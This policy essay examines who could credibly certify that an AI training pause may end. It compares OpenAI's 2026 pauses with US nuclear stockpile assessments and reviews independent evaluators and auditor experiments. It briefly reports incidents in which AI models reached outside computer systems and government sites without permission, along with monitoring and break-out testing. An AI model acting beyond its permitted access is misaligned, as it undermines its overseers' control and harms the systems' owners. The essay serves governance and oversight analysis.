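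The public, by contrast, favors caution. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. That majority may not protect a cautious certifier, because most of them will not choose a candidate or call a senator over the issue, while a company facing a loss of billions will do much more. Gulf oil workers and suppliers were a small part of the American public, but one senator who represented some of them held up the appointment of the president's budget director.

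Timing could make this worse. Salazar first suspended drilling less than six weeks after the explosion, when oil was still leaking and the spill was on television every night. By October, BP had plugged the well, but the job losses continued. If a government paused AI after a serious accident, public support for the certifier would probably be strongest in the first months, before anyone expected a certificate. That support might be much weaker by the time the certifier had to refuse one.

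## Two cases where the preparing body was also the judge

In 2026 OpenAI twice halted some of its training, did the safety work it thought necessary and decided for itself when to resume. The United States stopped nuclear explosive tests in 1992, and every year the laboratories that design its warheads report on whether testing needs to resume. In both cases the people who did the preparatory work also judged readiness, but the laboratories do so under a law that requires others to challenge their judgment.

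### OpenAI slows down

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, in July and on 20 September, in which its models reached outside computer systems without permission.

The first pause had a second cause. On 7 August the company announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. Its own safety framework required it to slow work on such a model until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

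OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Some of the training had already restarted, so the public learned of the pause and its partial end on the same day. The pause was also narrow, since smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

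OpenAI set fairly clear conditions for restarting some of this work. Computing jobs that involved Astra had to move to more isolated systems with stricter security, and an engineer can check whether a job has moved. The condition for the largest run was vaguer. OpenAI wanted to use smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but didn't specify how much evidence would be enough.

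OpenAI had a much more precise rule for stopping than for restarting. When its monitoring system raises the most serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An equally precise rule for restarting would have kept the largest run on hold until named people had approved specified evidence.

Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did have critical hacking abilities. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had launched Astra by 11 September. OpenAI's framework calls for stronger safeguards at that level, so the launch didn't necessarily break the rules. But OpenAI had written the rules, tested the model, built the safeguards and judged them good enough.

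### The second pause

OpenAI announced another pause on 25 September. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Almost any new safeguard would count as additional, and only OpenAI could know whether it was confident. OpenAI would therefore meet its own condition whenever it felt ready, which made a false release almost impossible by this standard.

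Three days after this announcement, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety documentation for frontier training, and three days after that it resumed training. In between, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI tightened its security, cut its training systems off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Reuters did not report whether the company had also written the kind of safety documentation it had just recommended.

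The exercise was serious, since it exposed real faults, but it is weaker evidence that no others remained, because a team that finds many faults can still miss others. The condition OpenAI had announced also did not specify how long its defences had to hold before training could restart.

Training restarted on 1 October. OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so 22 days passed before the public could question the decision.

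Reuters didn't name anyone who had approved the restart, and OpenAI's August statement doesn't identify who would have to approve it. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a staff Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or an appointee makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. If OpenAI followed that procedure, the judge was Sam Altman or someone he had chosen. But it may not have, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework at the time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said some of the new protections went beyond the existing version, according to 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a report for a Chinese financial news site.

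Reuters reported no outside review of the restart either. OpenAI had written in August that it intended to involve external organisations. METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI safety, had examined its internal systems in a pilot earlier in the year and found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not checked the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October. OpenAI did not announce agreements with embedded evaluators until November, a month after dismissing three of its own safety researchers.

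### What the pauses cost OpenAI

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to resume. Its revenue rose 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion and some shareholders were disappointed, according to *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business site Yicai. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was more than $11.5 billion. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) noted that OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

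OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, had not joined the August pause. Anthropic had just announced that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Altman wanted the whole field to agree on safety standards but promised to "act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). In September, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

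Some of the pressure favoured caution. Condon reported that lawmakers and technical experts were urging AI companies to slow down, and anyone thinking of buying OpenAI's shares might have feared another incident more than a short delay. OpenAI was also short of computing power. So many people were using Astra that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui. Chips that aren't training a new model may be able to serve paying customers instead, so a pause of a week or two may have cost less than it appeared. A year-long pause would cost more because customers would leave for better models.

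OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. Mia Glaese, who leads its safety and alignment work, said in August that "we are very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. Commercial pressure evidently didn't stop the company from pausing. But it could still have resumed too soon, and outsiders had little evidence for judging whether it had. Some online commenters cited by 刘 wondered whether AI companies would start using safety as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. They had no evidence that OpenAI had done so, but an outsider would struggle to tell such an excuse from a real safety pause.

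### The price of ending nuclear tests

The United States carried out its last nuclear explosive test in Nevada in September 1992. A few days later Congress's nine-month moratorium became law, and President Clinton extended it in 1993. Clinton signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosive tests in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, so the halt has depended on each president choosing to continue it.

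The weapons laboratories had helped to defeat an earlier attempt to ban nuclear testing. In 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, which design the nuclear parts of American warheads, met President Carter to argue for continued testing. Harold Agnew of Los Alamos later said that he and his Livermore colleague had changed Carter's mind.

In the 1990s the laboratories received a large research programme, known as stockpile stewardship, in return for giving up tests. The programme was one of several conditions Clinton attached when he announced in August 1995 that he would seek a complete ban. Scientists would study ageing warheads with supercomputers, powerful lasers and X-ray machines instead of exploding them. The government planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on the programme for ten years.

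The Energy Department's budget for nuclear weapons was about $3.2 billion in 1995, or roughly $6.6 billion in 2024 prices. By 2024 it had reached about $19 billion, almost three times as much after inflation. This increase overstates what the laboratories gained from the halt, because much of it pays for rebuilding warheads and the factories that make them, work that presidents of both parties wanted.

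Clinton also said he would be prepared to leave the treaty and resume testing if the Secretaries of Defense and Energy told him they could no longer certify a type of weapon critical to deterrence. The laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for the military's nuclear forces, would advise the secretaries.

### How the yearly assessment works

Clinton ordered the first assessments in 1995, and Congress wrote the process into law in 2002. It has six main steps.

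1. Technicians take a few warheads of each type out of the stockpile, dismantle them and look for faults. The laboratories add results from flights with dummy warheads, from computer simulations and from experiments that use plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.
2. Scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore assess the weapons for which their own laboratory is responsible, while a third laboratory, Sandia, covers the non-nuclear parts. Los Alamos and Livermore also evaluate each other's weapons.
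3. Each director sets up a "red team", which includes experts from the other laboratories. The team challenges the assessments and gives its findings to the director.
4. By 1 December each director reports to the Secretary of Energy on whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and on whether any problem requires an underground nuclear test.
5. The head of Strategic Command makes a separate assessment, with advice from a different panel of experts, and sends it to the Secretary of Defense.
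6. The two Secretaries have until 1 February to pass all the reports to the president. They can add comments but cannot change the reports. The president then has until 15 March to send everything to Congress.

Much of the technical judgement in the second step concerns margins. Scientists estimate how far a component's expected performance exceeds the minimum the weapon needs to work, and divide that margin by their uncertainty. Suppose a component must deliver at least 100 units of energy and they expect 130, give or take 15. The margin is 30, twice the uncertainty, so they can be fairly confident. If ageing lowered the expected energy to 120 and raised the uncertainty to 20, the ratio would fall to one, and the laboratory would have to repair the weapon, learn more about it or ask for a test.

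The calculation makes disagreements easier to locate but doesn't resolve them. The same scientists estimate both the margin and the uncertainty, and neither estimate includes faults nobody has thought of. This is one reason to have a rival laboratory repeat the work.

### Outside reviews and the laboratories' interests

The directors have never reported that they need a test. That could mean the weapons are sound, or that nobody wants to endanger a programme worth billions of dollars. The best evidence that the weapons are sound comes from reviewers outside the laboratories.

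JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances, advises the US government on technical questions. In 1995 it concluded that the country could have high confidence in the weapons it planned to keep, and that very small nuclear tests would add little to that confidence. A National Academies committee agreed in 2012 that the United States could maintain its weapons without explosive tests, as long as it provided enough money and skilled staff. Some members of such panels had worked at the laboratories, but their jobs did not depend on the answer.

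JASON has also contradicted the laboratories' case for new work. In the 2000s the laboratories' directors supported a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead. They argued that small changes to old warheads would accumulate until certifying them without tests became difficult. Earlier official estimates had put the life of the plutonium cores in existing weapons at about 45 to 60 years. In 2006 JASON reviewed newer research and found that most types of core should last at least a century. This removed one of the arguments for the new warhead, and Congress soon stopped paying for it.

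The research that JASON reviewed came from Los Alamos and Livermore, so the laboratories' own scientists had produced and handed over evidence against a project their directors wanted. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the laboratories simply bend results to suit their budgets. But when JASON reported in 2009 that the government could extend the life of existing warheads for decades with methods like those already in use, the directors replied, in letters to a congressman, that the report's public summary understated the difficulties.

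JASON depends on government contracts, which limits its independence. After the Defense Department ended its main contract in 2019, the group kept going on a temporary contract from an organisation it might criticise, the part of the Energy Department that oversees the laboratories.

Critics of the laboratories disagree about which way money biases them. Paine and McKinzie, in *End Run* (1997), a report for the Natural Resources Defense Council, argued that stewardship went far beyond maintaining existing weapons and would help the laboratories design new ones. Livermore's laser, the National Ignition Facility, eventually cost about $3.5 billion, roughly three times an early estimate, and some retired weapons scientists thought it did little to maintain warheads. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, has objected that the laboratories' directors also head the companies that run them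 under contract. Supporters of testing worry instead that directors whose funding depends on stewardship will be slow to admit it has failed.

The directors have usually said that the weapons are sound and will remain so if the programme continues, which is consistent with both complaints. They would lose money if they reported that a smaller programme would do. If they reported that only a test could settle a problem, they would be admitting that stewardship had fallen short, although tests would also bring money. At a Senate hearing shortly before the 1999 treaty vote, the directors expressed confidence in the weapons but would not guarantee that stewardship could replace tests indefinitely. That answer protected their funding, but it also reasonably described an unfinished research programme.

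### A call to resume testing

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. He cited other countries' testing as the reason, not any fault the laboratories had found in an American weapon. Three days later the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would involve weapon systems but no nuclear explosions. Trump maintained that Russia and China were testing secretly. In February 2026 an American official accused China of setting off a small nuclear explosion in June 2020. China denied it, and the international body that monitors the test ban could not confirm it.

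A president can therefore order a test even if every director reports that none is needed. In the terms used for an AI pause, the directors find facts and judge the remaining risk, while the president is the deciding authority. The directors' reports still make it harder to present a political decision as a technical one. In October 2025, for example, anyone could compare the president's announcement with three decades of assessments of whether the weapons needed testing.

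The Energy Department has estimated that it would need six to ten months to prepare a simple nuclear test and two to three years to prepare one with full scientific instruments, which would give Congress time to object. An AI company whose chips and staff are ready could restart a training run within days of a decision.

### How the two judges compare

Neither case had a numerical exit condition. The directors at least answer the same question every year, and Congress set it years before they see the evidence. Five days after the incident, OpenAI announced the condition for ending its second pause, and it restarted training within another week. It had little time to do better, but it could have written general rules for restarting before July, as it had for stopping.

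The nuclear assessment includes three kinds of challenge, some more valuable than others. A red team reports to the director whose work it criticises, so a determined director could ignore it. A rival laboratory has more reason to find faults, since its reputation doesn't depend on the weapon. Strategic Command is even further removed, because its head answers to a different Secretary and would have to rely on the weapons in a war. OpenAI's closest equivalent was its team of AI agents, which found real flaws but worked for the company and had no way to object to a restart.

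AI companies could review each other's work, as Los Alamos and Livermore do. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, might attack each other's defences before a restart. But the weapons laboratories can share secrets because one government owns both, whereas an AI company would be letting a competitor study its most valuable systems. The competitor might also exaggerate faults to keep its rival's training on hold.

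The laboratories publish less than OpenAI, which described its new safeguards in some detail. The laboratories' assessments are secret, and the public usually sees only a sentence or two confirming that no test is needed. But OpenAI chose what to disclose and when, while the laboratory directors must report by a fixed date to people who can question them and cut their budgets. Even if the president doesn't forward the reports, the directors and the head of Strategic Command must brief Congress themselves. An AI certifier with secrets to protect could work the same way, as long as some of the people receiving its reports had no stake in the answer.

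The two judges also had opposite financial interests. OpenAI gained from resuming and had no preparation budget to lose, so it was mainly tempted to resume too early. The laboratories receive much of their money because the halt continues. If that money distorts their reports, they would be more likely to overlook a problem that required a test, or to overstate how much research is needed to avoid testing.

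The directors, however, certify that a halt can continue, while an AI certifier would certify that one can end. A director can report good news without endangering the halt or the laboratory's funding, but a preparation body that reported good news about AI safety would be ending the pause, and perhaps its own budget. The laboratories' record is therefore evidence that a well-funded body can help sustain a halt for more than 30 years under outside scrutiny, but it is little evidence of whether such a body would declare its own work finished. The nearest nuclear equivalent would be a director volunteering that stewardship researchers had learned enough and the program could shrink. The law requires directors to report whether their scientific tools are adequate, but not whether they have more than they need.

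The directors' task is also easier than an AI certifier's would be. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped, and the directors are judging whether weapons based on that experience still work. An AI certifier would have no such record. If a director wrongly approves one type of warhead, the country has others and can still test later, whereas ending an AI pause by mistake might be impossible to reverse.

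## Independent certifiers: what independence requires and who has it

Reviewers from outside the nuclear weapons laboratories gave the public better reason to believe the laboratories' assessments. A law on an AI pause could go further and require a certifier that does none of the preparation, so that it never judges its own research. But whoever chooses the certifier, pays it and gives it access to the evidence may still want a particular answer.

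### Six things to check

A company or government can call almost any certifier independent. Outsiders can test the claim by asking who appoints the certifier, who pays it, who can dismiss it, what access it has, who controls what it publishes, and where its staff work next. Most of the answers are usually in a statute, contract or budget.

Whoever appoints a certifier can influence the verdict without anyone behaving dishonestly. Experts disagree about how much evidence a release would need, and many have published their views, so a minister who wants the pause to end or to continue can look for an expert who is likely to reach that verdict.

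A certifier's financial independence depends mostly on whether it would lose money by giving an unwelcome answer. A company can pay an auditor without much danger if somebody else picks the auditor and sets the fee. Public money can be worse if a ministry that wants AI development to resume sets the certifier's budget every year.

Letting a contract lapse or leaving the top job empty can also amount to dismissal. After Enron's accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Levies on those companies fund the board, and its members serve five-year terms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could at first remove a member only for good cause. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010 because the president could not freely dismiss the SEC's commissioners either, and the Constitution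 did not allow two layers of protection. Congress may therefore be unable to shield an AI certifier from dismissal as fully as it would like.

A certifier can be fully independent but know nothing useful if it has no access to the company. Evaluators who work inside a company can investigate whatever surprises them, which they can't do if they see only documents the company has selected. But if the company can withdraw that access at will, it has leverage over the evaluators.

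Control over publication matters even when nobody can alter the verdict, because a company that removes the evidence from a report leaves readers to take the conclusion on trust. An evaluator with the right to disclose that evidence was removed can at least warn them.

The evidence on whether the prospect of a later job biases evaluators is mixed. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit-rating analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally pursued their cases harder, perhaps to show off their skill. The findings may differ because a law firm wants to hire a formidable lawyer, while a company awaiting a rating wants a good rating. Staff who leave a certifier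 for an AI company they have judged are in much the same position as the analysts. American law bars a bank's senior examiner from working for that bank for a year after leaving the regulator, and an AI law could set the same rule for certifiers' staff.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such arrangements change what auditors report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 its environmental regulator had required heavily polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The factory chose the auditor, negotiated the price and could hire someone else the next time.

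In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative with the regulator over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules, while the rest kept the old rules as a comparison group.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random instead of letting the factories choose them. A central fund paid each auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements. Other engineers then revisited a random sample of the factories and repeated some of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

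The researchers also took repeat measurements at factories under the old rules and found that auditors had reported false readings. The auditors reported that only 7% of factories were above the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59% were. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of reports under the old rules wrongly showed a factory obeying the law. The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 6%.

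Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which makes it hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest people. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between factories. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear the regulator once it received accurate reports.

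In 2015 the regulator made random assignment the rule across the state. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a related experiment by the same researchers and regulator. Doubling inspections at randomly chosen factories barely reduced pollution, partly because the extra visits found few of the extreme violations that the regulator was willing to punish.

Because the four changes were made together, nobody can tell how much each contributed, and a law that copied only the random assignment might achieve much less. The repeat checks also relied on a fact that any competent engineer could measure. A second team could similarly repeat a sample of an AI certifier's tests to check whether they were reported honestly, but it could not measure the true chance of a catastrophe to check the certifier's estimate. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about finding facts than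 about judging the risk that remains.

### Requiring several certifiers to agree

Even an honest certifier makes mistakes, and requiring a second approval can catch some of them. Suppose a certifier wrongly approves a release 10% of the time when the exit conditions don't hold, and wrongly refuses 10% of the time when they do. If two such certifiers must both approve, and their errors are unrelated, the rate of wrong approvals falls to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But both will approve a justified release only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the rate of wrong refusals rises to 19%.

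With three certifiers and a majority vote, a wrong decision requires at least two to err. The chance that exactly two err is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7%, and the chance that all three do is 0.1%. The total is 2.8%, for both false releases and false holds. If a company needs approval from only one of the three, the chance of a false release rises to 27.1%. Letting a company shop around among honest auditors has the same effect, even if no one has formally adopted that rule.

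These figures assume that the certifiers' errors are unrelated, which is unlikely for an AI pause. The certifiers might use the same tests, rely on the same company's data or answer to the same government. The last two columns of the table instead assume that half of each certifier's errors come from a cause that misleads all of them at once.

| Rule for release | False release, unrelated errors | False hold, unrelated errors | False release, half shared | False hold, half shared |
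|---|---|---|---|---|
| One certifier | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two must agree | 1% | 19% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Two out of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Three must agree | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.0% | 19.2% |

When certifiers share errors, false releases can't fall below 5%, no matter how many certifiers a law requires. A third certifier with a different funder and different methods helps more than three that resemble one another.

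Whether to require unanimity depends on how much worse a false release is than a false hold. If the certifiers' errors are unrelated, requiring two out of two approvals instead of two out of three lowers the false release rate by 1.8 percentage points and raises the false hold rate by 16.2 points. If the conditions are as likely to be met as not, the stricter rule is worthwhile only when a false release does more than nine times as much harm as a false hold. People who fear extinction would easily accept that ratio, but others might not.

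Repeated applications weaken the protection. If the conditions stay unmet for five years and a single certifier reassesses them each year, with an independent 10% chance of error each time, the chance of at least one false release is 41%. It is about 13% if two of three certifiers must agree, and 5% if there are two and both must agree. In practice a certifier's errors would probably persist from year to year, which would lower the total chance, but applying repeatedly would still give a company a better chance of release than applying once.

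### The American and British institutes

The US government already has a body that tests frontier models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the Commerce Department, but its officials now informally report to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been filling in. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

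In October the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The official explanation, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), was that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI. Some critics worried that the center's findings could be altered or muted to please the industry, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money.

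A certifier is no use if the president ignores it, and CAISI needs more money, since it gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. But the president might well be the one who decides when an American pause ends. If the certifier works for the person who decides, the public learns little more from a certificate than from the decision itself.

CAISSI has a role in the administration's voluntary framework for testing models before release, but the government has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what CAISSI examines or whether a company has passed. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to the president in September, argued that any process for reviewing frontier AI must be public. Congress could give CAISSI a firmer legal basis. A House discussion draft from June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence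 Act of 2026* (2026), has a section on the center under its former name and a separate part on independent verification.

The UK AI Security Institute has more money, and it continues to publish research and some of its test results. But it is part of a government department, so ministers control its budget and could close it or replace its leaders. It also depends on companies' consent, as Anthropic showed when it decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1. British civil service rules can make senior officials wait before taking a related private job, which gives the institute some protection that private evaluators lack. The British government also has an interest in the answer, because it wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

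The British and American institutes could check each other, as Los Alamos and Livermore do. The British institute's verdict would be most valuable when the American government badly wanted to end the pause, unless the United States had made British agreement a condition of something else.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has given outsiders more access than most companies have. In October 2026 it gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

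METR is fairly well protected from financial pressure. By its own account, it relies on donors and refuses funding from AI companies and donations from staff at frontier AI companies. In August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need business from any one company. However, it uses a lot of free computing from the companies it assesses. The UK AI Security Institute is one of its donors, so a rule requiring METR and the institute to agree would not provide two entirely separate opinions.

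The first results came on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff had put in the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, and had interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

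METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR was free to state its main conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a good reason, and would be a better one during a pause, but removing the evidence leaves the public with little means of checking METR's judgment.

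Weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had argued that the science of losing control of AI is so young that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can, and that readers should not have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard questions. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Publishing evidence also exposes evaluators who are too friendly to the company. The November assessment can't fully meet that standard. A partial remedy would be to show the unredacted evidence to a second group of experts, much as JASON sees nuclear secrets, and let them say publicly whether it supports the conclusion.

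METR has nevertheless contradicted Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left out the point about the threshold.

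Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Some of METR's staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The rules for accountants would probably treat such ties as conflicts of interest. METR had disclosed the ties itself, which counts in its favour but doesn't remove them.

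METR has been equally frank about how depending on companies affects its work. For a pilot study of four companies early in 2026, it let each company withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good working relationships influenced this design and some smaller choices, such as which redactions to contest. METR also left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Each omission may have been reasonable, but enough of them will make a certifier's report more favorable than the evidence supports.

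Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners who work inside large banks. The access is similar, but bank examiners have more power, because a bank can't ask them to leave and they work for an authority that can restrict its business. METR once warned in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it did not claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. Its access is far better now, but it still can't stop Anthropic from doing anything.

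### OpenAI's assessors and the three researchers it dismissed

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

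Four assessors would reduce errors in the way the table shows only if they all answered the same question. If each examines a different part of OpenAI's work and has a 10% chance of missing a serious fault, a fault in any one part still has a 10% chance of getting through. OpenAI also chose all four and negotiated what each would examine. Their interests do differ, however. Goodfire sells tools for examining the inner workings of models, and its investors include Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a mistake in its methods could affect both.

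The arrangements began a month after a dispute over how OpenAI's staff had dealt with METR. On 9 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

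The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, all three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from openly disagreeing about safety.

Outsiders can't settle who is right, because the evidence is largely information that OpenAI considers confidential. Both accounts could also be partly true. Employees can break a genuine confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and a company that enforces the rule sincerely can still frighten their colleagues. Whatever happened, embedded evaluators learn a great deal from talking to staff. They will learn less if staff think a frank conversation could get them fired, even if the evaluators' formal access stays the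 same. A contract could reduce this problem by listing what staff may tell an evaluator without permission, and by letting someone outside the company review any dismissal that concerns such a conversation.

The case also shows how often people move between evaluators and companies. In 2025 Korbak was working at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research. If the researchers' account is accurate, evaluators who join a company can bring their habits with them, as can company staff who join an evaluator.

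### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found.

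The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year. They set no date for finishing an audit. They have until 31 January to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so the auditors may start work a month before those standards exist. The companies will write the standards as well as choose the auditors, which leaves an auditor with little to enforce.

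Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour accredited auditors, but the criticism is fair. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that helped design the controls it is reviewing, or that agrees to a scope too narrow to include the main risks. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

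Anthropic's use of the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator shows why evaluators need a rule on conflicts of interest. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership under which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude and help sell it to clients. Accenture may still assess Anthropic's safeguards honestly. But American rules forbid an accounting firm to have this kind of direct business relationship with a company it audits, and the accord has no similar rule.

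This is close to the system Gujarat had before the experiment, with each company choosing and presumably paying its own auditor. AI companies may have more reason than a dye factory to want a truthful report, since they fear a disaster that would ruin them, but they also have far more to lose from a refusal. The single auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023 would have been safer, because no company could have replaced it on its own.

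The table sets out how the candidates compare.

| Candidate | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Access | Publication | Rules on next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | US administration | US taxpayers | US administration | Voluntary for companies | Research no longer public | Federal ethics rules |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | UK taxpayers | UK government | Voluntary for companies | Research and some test results | Possible wait for senior staff |
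| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors, with free computing from Anthropic | Anthropic can end access | Employee-like, for six people | METR publishes, Anthropic can redact | Not stated |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Not stated | OpenAI (implied) | Within an agreed scope | Assessors publish, OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | Not stated |
| Auditors under the accord | Each company | Each company (implied) | Each company (implied) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

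Every candidate would have to change before it could serve as an independent certifier of a pause. METR has the best combination of money and access, but Anthropic could end the access. The government institutes could acquire legal powers, but politicians control the institutes. Commercial auditors have many staff and long experience of checking whether organisations follow their own procedures, which would be useful for the more factual exit conditions.

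### Too few experts

Perhaps a few hundred people could competently judge whether a frontier model is safe, and AI companies employ many of them. Random assignment of auditors worked in Gujarat because the state had plenty of firms able to measure pollution. If there were only three or four competent AI evaluators, a company could get to know all of them, and a rule requiring several to agree would need them all.

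A strict ban on conflicts of interest would make the shortage of experts worse. The grant reviewers whom Li studied knew more about work close to their own, and excluding them would have done more harm than their bias did. As a compromise, a certifier could let experts with recent company ties explain and criticise the evidence but not vote.

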